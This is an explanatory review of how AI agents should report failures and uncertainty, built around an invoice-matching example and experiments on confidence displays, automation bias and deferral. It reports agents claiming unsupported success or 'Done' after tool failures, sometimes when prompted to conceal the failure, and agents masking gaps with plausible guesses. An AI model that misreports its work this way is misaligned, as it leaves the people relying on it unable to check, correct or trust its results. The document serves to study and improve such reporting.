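# What an AI system should tell people when it fails or is unsure

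## What a person needs to know when an AI system fails or is unsure

AI systems that act on a person's behalf sometimes stop before finishing a task, and sometimes finish with a result that may be wrong. Either way, the person has to decide whether to accept the result, check it, repair it or start again. The problem is older than modern AI. Pilots and power-plant operators have faced it since automatic controllers took over their routine work. Now doctors who read scans with software and office workers who give errands to agents face it too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a file system, or a body such as a robot's. A hand-off is when a system passes a decision or unfinished work to a person, and what the person does next depends heavily on what the system's message contains.

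Suppose a clerk asks an agent to reconcile 200 supplier invoices, which means matching each invoice to the purchase order it bills for. The agent matches 185 by supplier, order number and amount. Ten invoices have no order number, so the agent guesses by choosing the order with the nearest amount. It can't open the files for the other five. If the agent then reports only "Done," the clerk can't tell from the report that ten matches are guesses and five invoices are still unmatched.

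The clerk will naturally assume that word covers all 200. If she does, some of the ten guesses will probably put costs against the wrong orders, and five suppliers will wait for their money until they complain. Checking a sample would help only a little, because the message doesn't identify the doubtful invoices. If she opens ten invoices at random, the chance that she misses all fifteen guessed or unread ones is about 45%. If the message had listed those fifteen, she could have gone straight to them. Real agents often send reports like this one, which carry little information. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build on their own earlier code. The agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed, so such a report raises the odds that the work is sound by a factor of only 1.4.

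### Stopping, doubting and not noticing

The invoices contain three different problems, and a message can do different things about each.

With the five unopened files, the agent has stopped and its log contains the error. To report accurately, it only needs to copy that fact into its message, but agents do not always do so. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. Under ordinary instructions, they found unsupported claims of success in 22.8% of the replies. However, in the first three models they tested, these claims came mostly from prompts that forced a choice or asked the model to conceal the failure, and the rate was close to zero with neutral prompts.

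The ten guesses are low-confidence completions, meaning finished results that the system has reason to think may be wrong. When the agent picks an order, it has some measure of how poor the fit is, but the guess enters the ledger in the same format as the 185 sound matches, so nobody reading the ledger can tell them apart.

Some errors leave no trace in the system. If a supplier mistypes an order number, and the wrong number happens to belong to another of its orders for the same amount, the agent has no reason to doubt the match and will report no doubt. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents' own reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases. Failing tests often caught what the reasoning had missed, but a ledger has no such tests. The clerk therefore needs help that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement, either a warning in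 advance that it does badly with certain invoices or evidence beside each match that lets her spot the mistake herself.

### Before, during and after the task

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sorts what an agent must convey to its user partly by time. The user needs to know what the agent can do and is about to do before the work starts, what it is doing during the work, and afterwards whether it achieved the goal and what else it changed.

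It is hard to tell people beforehand what an agent can do. Bansal and colleagues describe a request to ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset of leaves, which it answered with a chart of simulated data. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the command line where it ran code had no internet access. A user who knew only about the browsing would have expected the real dataset. Full documentation doesn't solve this problem for most people because it is too long. The document describing GPT-4 is more than 60 pages.

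A message during the task gives the person a chance to step in. The invoice agent could ask about missing order numbers at its first guess, before making nine more. But each message takes attention, and Bansal and colleagues imagine a social-media agent that sends so many updates about drafts and schedules that its user overlooks the important one. A report after the task interrupts nobody, but it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible. The delay hardly matters if the clerk's agent only matches invoices, but it matters a great deal if the agent also pays them.

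Specialists disagree about whether to focus on informing people while they use a system or before and after. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee largely concerned with military teams, describes the dispute. Some researchers argue that systems that learn will keep changing, so people's knowledge of them will go out of date and displays must show the system's state in real time. Others reply that people in demanding, time-pressed settings have no attention to spare for such displays and must get the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The committee left the question to further research, and the answer probably differs between a cockpit and an accounts office.

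### Why the person is badly placed at a hand-off

Handing a task over to a person assumes that they are ready to take it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people less likely to be ready. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

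Operators do both tasks badly, for reasons that automation creates. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions, which requires more skill than average. They also have little sense of the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act quickly after an alarm has only minimal information. Constant watching doesn't solve this, because even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A compulsory log doesn't solve it either, because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers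 without noticing what they are.

She also saw that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine without the crew's knowledge. When the autopilot could do no more, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The ten guessed invoices hide a failure in the same way, on a smaller scale. An agent that fills every gap in a ledger with a plausible entry removes the only visible sign of trouble.

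People whom automation has removed from direct control perform worse when they have to step in, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. According to Kaber and Endsley, these people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of what the system is doing, and lose manual skill. One remedy is to automate less. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, thirty students eliminated moving targets on a screen under ten levels of automation. They dealt with the most targets when they made the plans and the computer helped carry out the actions. The National Academies committee, drawing on two more decades of research, judged that intermediate levels of automation improve people's awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem. It added that greater transparency helps only once the person has turned their attention to the system.

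Unlike a pilot whose aircraft is falling, the clerk has time to read the system's message. But the loss of knowledge that comes from delegating a task applies fully to office work. If she had matched the invoices by hand, she would have noticed that one supplier had stopped printing order numbers. Because she delegated the job, she has to learn this from the message or discover it herself.

A further difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it leads people both to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the system did not prompt them (errors of omission). The clerk makes the first error if she approves a guess even though the amounts differ, and the second if she never chases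 the five unread files. The review also found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was a simulation with a deliberately high error rate, so the drop may not be as large in a hospital, but its direction fits earlier research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review on medical education,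 reports that the bias toward accepting an AI's output grows as the output becomes harder to check. If so, a message that makes the output easier to check helps more than one that only urges caution.

### Confidence, calibration, reliance and deferral

Research on these problems often uses the terms confidence and calibration. Confidence is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer or action is right. For example, the invoice agent might give one of its guesses a 60% chance of being right. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the agent gives each of the ten guesses a 60% chance and six prove correct, it is well calibrated on them.

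Calibration alone does not tell the clerk which matches to check. Suppose all 185 well-founded matches are right, along with those six guesses. An agent that gave 98% confidence to each of its 195 matches would be well calibrated too, since 191 are right, but the clerk would not know which four were wrong. A single figure can also combine several kinds of doubt. Endsley and Jones, whose 2012 model the National Academies report presents, separate doubt about the data (a blurred scan), what the data mean (which order the invoice belongs to), what will happen next, and whether a chosen action will turn out well.

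Reliance means acting on the system's output. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, as when the clerk approves a bad guess. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called this "misuse". Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, as when the clerk redoes the 185 correct matches by hand. A message that reduces one problem can easily cause the other. For example, always asking the clerk to check everything would protect her from the bad guesses but use up most of the time the agent had saved her.

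Deferral is the system's decision to leave a case to the person. The agent defers if it leaves the ten difficult invoices unmatched and passes them to the clerk. Some researchers call this abstention or selective prediction.

### What a message can contain

A message can be as short as a status and as long as a full record of the work. For the invented invoice task, the possible parts might look like this:

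| Part of the message | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Status | 185 matched, 10 guessed, 5 not opened |
| Confidence | About 60% for each of the 10 guesses |
| Tentative answer | Invoice 88 probably belongs to order 4127 |
| Cause | The 5 unopened files need a password |
| Steps taken | Tried each file twice; looked for other copies in the supplier's folder |
| Options | Ask the suppliers for new copies, or enter the 5 invoices by hand |
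| Evidence | Invoice 88 and order 4127 side by side, with the differing amounts marked |

Little of this is new. Bainbridge cites a 1981 list by Thompson of the advice a computer can give an operator: underlying causes, relative importance, alternative actions, and how to carry them out. Relative importance is easy to forget, but the clerk should see an unread invoice for $90,000 before one for $40.

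The format of the message may matter as well as its contents. When Zhu and colleagues required every reply to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action), unsupported claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, and useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. A plain instruction to be transparent reduced unsupported claims only to 9.3%. The experiment cannot show which field caused the improvement, because wording and format changed together. It also included no tasks in which the tool had succeeded, so the four fields might lead agents to report problems that don't exist.

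Sending all seven parts every time would obscure what the person needs to know. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 104 studies that cues about a system should help people rely on it to the right degree without adding to their burden. A paragraph of reasoning for each of the 185 sound matches would make the fifteen lines the clerk needs hard to find.

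### Five views

Researchers differ over which part of the message matters most. The National Academies committee wants systems to show their confidence, because people's confidence in an output affects whether they act on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, hold that agents should defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts, and some researchers on selective prediction would hand over such cases without showing the system's tentative answer. Robotics researchers who study recovery from faults favour explaining why the task stopped, so that the person can fix the problem. Conlon and colleagues, whose 2024 survey Wang and colleagues summarize, emphasize self-assessment, in which agents estimate and communicate their own abilities so that people can learn their weak spots before delegating. Bansal and colleagues prioritize verification and want agents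 to supply evidence, such as links from each result to its primary source, so that users can check the work themselves.

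## Showing how sure the system is

The argument for showing a system's confidence is that it lets people rely on the system selectively. They can accept its output when it is likely to be right and use their own judgement when it is likely to be wrong. In principle, this gives better results than either the person or the system would achieve alone. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help people tell when the system is likely to be wrong, because the figure is the same for every case.

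### Following whoever is more likely to be right

The rule behind this view is to follow the system when it is more likely to be right than you are, and to trust yourself otherwise. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes this as the ideal for decisions people and AI systems make together.

Suppose a system and a person each judge the same 100 cases. The system is right on 95% of 60 cases and 55% of the other 40, so it gets 57 + 22 = 79 right. The person is right on 70% of the cases in each group, so she gets 70 right. If she can't tell the groups apart, her best policy is to accept all the system's answers and get 79 right. If the system shows calibrated confidence, 95% on the first group and 55% on the second, she can accept its answers on the 60 (57 right) and decide the other 40 herself (28 right), for a total of 85 right.

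All six extra correct answers come from the 40 doubtful cases, and they depend on her being better than the system on those cases. Suppose she still gets 70 right overall but struggles with the same cases as the system, scoring 80% on the 60 and 55% on the 40. Following the rule then gives 57 + 22 = 79 correct answers, the same as the system alone. The confidence figures are as accurate as before, but her answers to the doubtful cases are no better than the system's.

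A percentage also has an advantage over a warning flag, because people differ in how much doubt they can accept, and a percentage lets them apply their own cut-off instead of the designer's. The clerk with the 200 invoices can accept, reject or check each match. If a check takes five minutes and always finds the error, and a wrong match takes an hour to correct later, she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 5/60, or about 8%. For a small invoice where an error would take only ten minutes to correct, she should check only when the chance is above 50%.

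People can also misjudge how sure a system is when it doesn't tell them. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people watched a human or an artificial agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed. They rated the artificial agent as more confident even when the two behaved identically. The gap was smaller for choices about emotions, which are more subjective. Matching invoices is not subjective, so the clerk may well read more certainty into a guess the agent doesn't label as one than into the same guess from a colleague.

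### Pilots and census records

An early test came from aviation, where ice on an aircraft can make it stall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, describe the display as showing both the current level and the trend.

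The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence for the view because the study measured what happened to the aircraft and compared case-by-case confidence with a fair alternative. However, the pilots were experts, and they could also tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response had worked.

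Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a task closer to office work. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's, which half of them could not see. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers used this format because earlier work found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

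Workers who weren't shown the AI's confidence chose its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who were shown it chose the AI's answer more often when confidence was above 80%. They relied on the AI more selectively, as the view predicts, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The reason is the same as in the second version of the 100-case example. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. By the rule, the average worker should always have followed the AI, so even perfect use of the figures would have helped very little. The workers already agreed with the AI in most cases where it was confident, and they were no more accurate than it was in the others. To give some workers an advantage, Zhang and colleagues also removed marital status from the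 AI's data and told these workers that they had this extra fact, but it made no significant difference to the final accuracy.

The experiment shows that people respond to confidence figures. The task left little room for the figures to help, so the experiment doesn't show that they are useless. People also seem to make only rough distinctions between figures. Seeing a figure between 50% and 80% changed behaviour very little, though a worker who is right 65% of the time should treat 55% and 75% quite differently.

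### The person's own chance of being right

To decide whether to rely on the system, a person has to compare its chance of being right with their own. A confidence display shows only the system's chance, and people often judge their own accuracy poorly. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) therefore built a system that estimated both, described in *Who Should I Trust*.

They used the same census task. Each participant first predicted a few cases. The system fitted simple decision rules to those answers, and the participant could then correct the rules. For each new case, the system found similar past cases with known answers and applied the participant's rules to them. It estimated the participant's chance of being right as the share of these cases that the rules got right, giving more weight to closer cases.

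Ma and colleagues then compared five groups, with 289 people in all. The AI alone was right on 70% of the cases.

| What people had | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both chances | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after deciding for themselves when their own chance was higher | 76.7% |
| The AI's answer only when its chance was higher | 75.4% |

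Showing the AI's confidence alone did not help. It made people agree with the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Showing both the AI's and the person's chances of being right did better, though the difference from showing confidence alone fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.078). The evidence is stronger for making people decide first on the cases where they were probably more accurate than the AI (p = 0.027). That method changes the order of work as well as the information shown, so the result only partly supports using displays.

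Many participants did not use the two figures as Ma and colleagues intended. Of the 59 people who saw both, 19 said they followed whichever was higher and 15 said they ignored them. Fourteen doubted that a system could estimate their ability, and one called the estimate "just a guess". The clerk might have the same doubt about a program that told her she was 70% likely to match an invoice correctly.

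Without such an estimate, people rely on how sure they feel when deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after allowing for which answer was correct. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible only if it is a good guide to accuracy.

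The system's confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. The effect is small, but it means that a person who compares their own confidence with the system's isn't comparing two independent opinions.

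Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, are more optimistic. They review experiments in which people made many decisions with an AI's advice and could choose when to use it. In one, people considered their own confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall record, and their choices came close to the best possible strategy. But they add that some laboratory tasks are simple enough for people to learn a good strategy quickly. They also think it matters whether people find out how their decisions to rely on the AI turned out. The clerk might not learn that a match was wrong until months later, if ever.

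### Numbers, hedges and highlighted words

The systems in these experiments chose between two answers, so one number could describe their confidence. A language model writes paragraphs that may contain many claims, and it can show doubt with a percentage, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or by marking part of the text.

Percentages are precise, but not everyone is comfortable with them. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advice, found that people who understand probability and other numerical ideas well react better to such advice. Phrases are more familiar, but their meaning is hard to control. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that came with each of many phrases:

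| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Reliance on "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" differed by 28 points, though most speakers would struggle to say how the two phrases differ. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be chance. The gap between the top of the table and the rest is too large to be chance. If the invoice agent put "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before each of its ten guesses, the clerk might throw out nearly all of them, including the six that are right. "I would answer it's" contains no claim to certainty, but people relied on it as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's".

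The effect of a hedge also depends on who seems to be doubting. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model when it was wrong. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes hedging that lowered both people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without making them more accurate. A hedge helps only if the model uses it more often on wrong answers than on right ones and readers respond to the difference. Hedging every answer just makes people more suspicious of all of them.

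The same summary mentions research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had seen had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. A clerk who has found several mistakes among matches marked 95% will probably stop believing the figure, whatever its format.

### Doubt about words, steps or the whole answer

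Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show which part of an answer is doubtful. They recruited 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a degree and none working in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model's prepared answers, four of which were right and four wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

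The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning, with its main claim, the arguments for and against, and a percentage for each. The last group saw the text with doubtful words shaded red, darker where the model was less certain, and could point at a word to see the number for it.

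Shading words raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4% without uncertainty information to 73.0%. Agreement rose on both wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) and right ones (from 83% to 89%). Red marks on a few words may have made the unmarked words look reliable, but the experiment did not test this. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

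The reasoning diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. With it, people opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. If so, this is a serious drawback, because the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages. Someone who studies the diagram carefully may feel that she has checked the answer even though she has consulted no independent source.

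People with the diagram searched the web on 34% of the questions where the model was wrong but only 16% of those where it was right. The group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. The diagram may therefore have directed some searches to questions where the model was wrong, while reducing the total number of searches.

A single percentage for the whole answer had the mildest effects. It did not significantly change agreement or the amount of checking, but it made people slightly less confident in their own answers, as the diagram did.

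None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People were right on 65.7% of the questions without uncertainty information, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single percentage, and these differences were not statistically significant. Shading made people agree more with the model's right and wrong answers alike, which was unlikely to improve accuracy because half the answers were wrong.

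Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about displays in general. The researchers deliberately left the model's estimates largely as current systems produce them, so they were often overconfident, and some participants noticed that the certainty did not match the quality of the answers. The displays also differed in the source of their estimates as well as their level of detail. The word shading used the probabilities the model assigns while generating text, but the other two used figures the model generated when prompted. Better estimates or a different design might change the result for any of the displays. The questions were also hard. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers got half of them right.

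Some of these problems arise because people have to work out what a mark means and what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that lists the doubtful points in a long answer in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Mei and colleagues compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

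Eighteen people, aged 18 to 26, prepared background material from a language model to hand off to a teammate. They could make only five checks and had to write a note on what they had checked and what was still uncertain. Each person did the task once with each display.

| Result | Labels on sentences | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
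| Quality of the hand-off note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. With so few participants, it is unclear whether U-Lens makes people more accurate. It clearly helped them choose where to look, which may be more useful to a clerk with time to check ten invoices out of 200. Much of the improvement probably came from the presentation, since the sentence labels and most of the U-Lens markings were based on the same method of estimating support.

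U-Lens users also saw a danger in being told where to look. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages, which offset some of the time saved. Six of the eighteen worried that moving from mark to mark interrupted their reading and made them understand the whole text less well.

### Whether decisions improve

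Across these experiments, confidence displays nearly always change what people do, but less often make them more accurate. These two effects are easy to confuse. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) credits Zhang and colleagues' experiment with improving joint accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues found only that people got better at judging when to rely on the AI. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also reports better reliance, with people who saw the AI's confidence following it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. That is an achievement, but its value depends on how good people's answers are when they don't follow the system.

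People's accuracy can also rise without their getting better at judging when to rely on the AI. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will improve their scores. The displays in that experiment led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy went up.

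Some results on accuracy are also favourable. Papantonis and Belle describe a 2021 experiment led by Gagan Bansal in which people and AI were about equally accurate alone, and did better together when people saw the AI's answer and confidence. In their own study, 112 people predicted salaries. They concluded that showing uncertainty was enough to improve performance, and that people's confidence in themselves strongly affected how well they did with the AI.

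In their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They tested whether people with AI did better than people alone, and whether they did better than the stronger of the two, person or AI, working alone. In the 100-case example, a person who scored 77 with the system's help would pass the first test, because she gets 70 alone, and fail the second, because the system gets 79.

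Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.23). Neither showing the AI's confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference to either result. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to these two features and more to how people and AI divide the task.

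The finding by Vaccaro and colleagues weakens the claim that showing confidence usually improves decisions, but it leaves open whether a good display can improve them under the right conditions. Their analysis compares experiments that showed confidence with experiments that did not, and these experiments also differed in tasks, participants and systems. It also averages cases where the person had something to add with cases where they did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect how such factors combine.

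Another result from Vaccaro and colleagues fits the rule well. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together beat the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the two together fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments they discuss, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so those people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

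This matters more as systems improve. If the system is better than the person even on its hardest cases, then under the rule she should always follow it, and seeing its confidence no longer helps her choose between its answer and her own. She can still use its confidence to decide when to spend time on a check or ask someone who knows more.

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that is limited to generative AI and updated automatically by AI agents. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations and when the work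 was divided between person and AI. The discussion of what helped does not mention confidence displays, so the 2024 result remains the best pooled estimate of their effect.

### The message the invoice agent would send

On this view, the agent should attach a figure to every match and put the least certain first. A single 60% for all ten guesses would hide differences between them. Suppose that the amounts are close on six invoices and further apart on four, so that the agent's estimates are 70% and 45%, which still average 60%. It might write:

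> I matched 195 of the 200 invoices and could not open the other 5. I am **least certain about 4 matches** (invoices 31, 102, 167 and 188), which are each about 45% likely to be right. These invoices have no order number, and the nearest order differs noticeably in amount. I am **uncertain about 6 matches** (invoices 12, 54, 79, 88, 120 and 143), which are each about 70% likely to be right. These also have no order number, but the amount is close. I am **nearly certain about the other 185 matches**, which are each about 99% likely to be right, because the supplier, order number and amount all agree.

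The clerk can do much more with this than with "Done." If a wrong match wastes an hour and a check takes five minutes, she should check all ten guesses. If errors matter little, she can check the first four and accept the other six, knowing that about two of those six are probably wrong. Unlike the workers with the census records, she can also look for information the agent didn't have, perhaps by telephoning the supplier.

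The message helps less with the five files that the agent couldn't open. The agent has no answer to attach a percentage to, and the clerk needs to know why the files wouldn't open and what she can do about it. The message doesn't help at all with the supplier's mistyped order number, because that match is among the 185 marked 99%. The message implies that she should check those matches last, which would be a problem even if the percentages were well calibrated, and those from language models often aren't.

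## Handing over the decision without showing the answer

A percentage beside a doubtful answer helps the clerk decide how far to trust it, but she still reads the answer. Some researchers argue that seeing a doubtful answer biases people even when they know it is doubtful, so the system should tell them it is deferring and withhold the answer. On this view, the invoice agent should give the clerk ten unmatched invoices without its guesses.

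People find it hard to set an AI's answer aside. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. The AI's answers improved their results overall, but on the pairs the AI got wrong, they did worse than their average without AI. Some of that drop may have occurred because those pairs were hard for anyone to judge. Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Fysh and Bindemann told some participants to ignore the AI. Correct AI answers still raised those participants' accuracy, so they must have been using the answers. A warning such as "don't rely on this guess" may therefore not be enough.

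### Choosing which cases to hand over

A system that defers needs a rule for choosing which cases to hand to a person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes one for photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten pictures contain no animal, because wind or heat set off the camera. Several volunteers had labelled each picture, so the researchers could treat their consensus as the right answer and measure how often a single volunteer agreed with it.

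An AI model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the picture contains an animal. The model is usually right when the score is close to 0 or 1. People do better than the model in a band of scores somewhere in between, and the rule defers every picture in that band to them. A limit on the share of pictures deferred keeps the rule from using more of people's time than the project can spare. To set the band, a program tries many pairs of cut-offs on past pictures and keeps the pair that gives the most correct answers within the limit.

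On those past pictures, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 99.4% of the time. Bondi and colleagues set the limit at 1% and estimated that people would then look at about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, which would take three hours instead of 302. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and only 57.7% of those it deferred, so the rule did pick out the pictures on which the model was little better than a coin toss.

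Some rules also depend on who will receive the case. In "learning to defer", a system learns whether to answer a case itself or pass it to a human expert. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. Under a rule of this kind, there is no reason for the agent to pass a smudged invoice to the clerk if she would find it just as hard to read.

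The gain in accuracy from deferring is the share of cases deferred, multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy and the system's on those cases. In the earlier example of 100 cases, that is 40% of 15 points, or 6 points. If the person, like the system, is right on only 55% of the deferred cases, her work on those 40 cases doesn't improve accuracy. A designer who knows only the person's overall accuracy can't tell whether deferring will help.

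### Announcing the deferral

The calculation also assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same whatever the system tells her. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 online participants, who each judged 80 pictures that the model had deferred. Each participant saw 20 pictures with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right on half of them.

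| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The right-hand column follows from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) People did best when they knew the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 points on average, and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder once they realized a picture was difficult, but the study did not measure effort or time.

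Seeing the prediction hurt people's accuracy on the pictures the model got wrong. On those, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with about 50.6% for people who saw the other messages or none. A wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points compared with no message, while a right one raised it by only 5.1.

These effects are unequal because people and the model tend to err on the same pictures. When the prediction was hidden, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so showing its prediction could correct few answers. The pictures it got wrong were usually hard for people too, which left more people open to persuasion. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they felt unsure of their own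 answer, as they often would with a deferred picture.

By these figures, showing a prediction adds 5.1 points when it is right and subtracts 8.7 when it is wrong, so it helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred pictures. The experiment was designed so that the model was right on 50%. Across all the pictures its rule deferred, it was right on 57.7%, and at that rate showing the prediction would lose less than one point. The case for hiding it is therefore weaker than the experiment suggests. The invoice agent, with six of its ten guesses right, would also fall just below 63%, if people treated invoices as these participants treated photographs.

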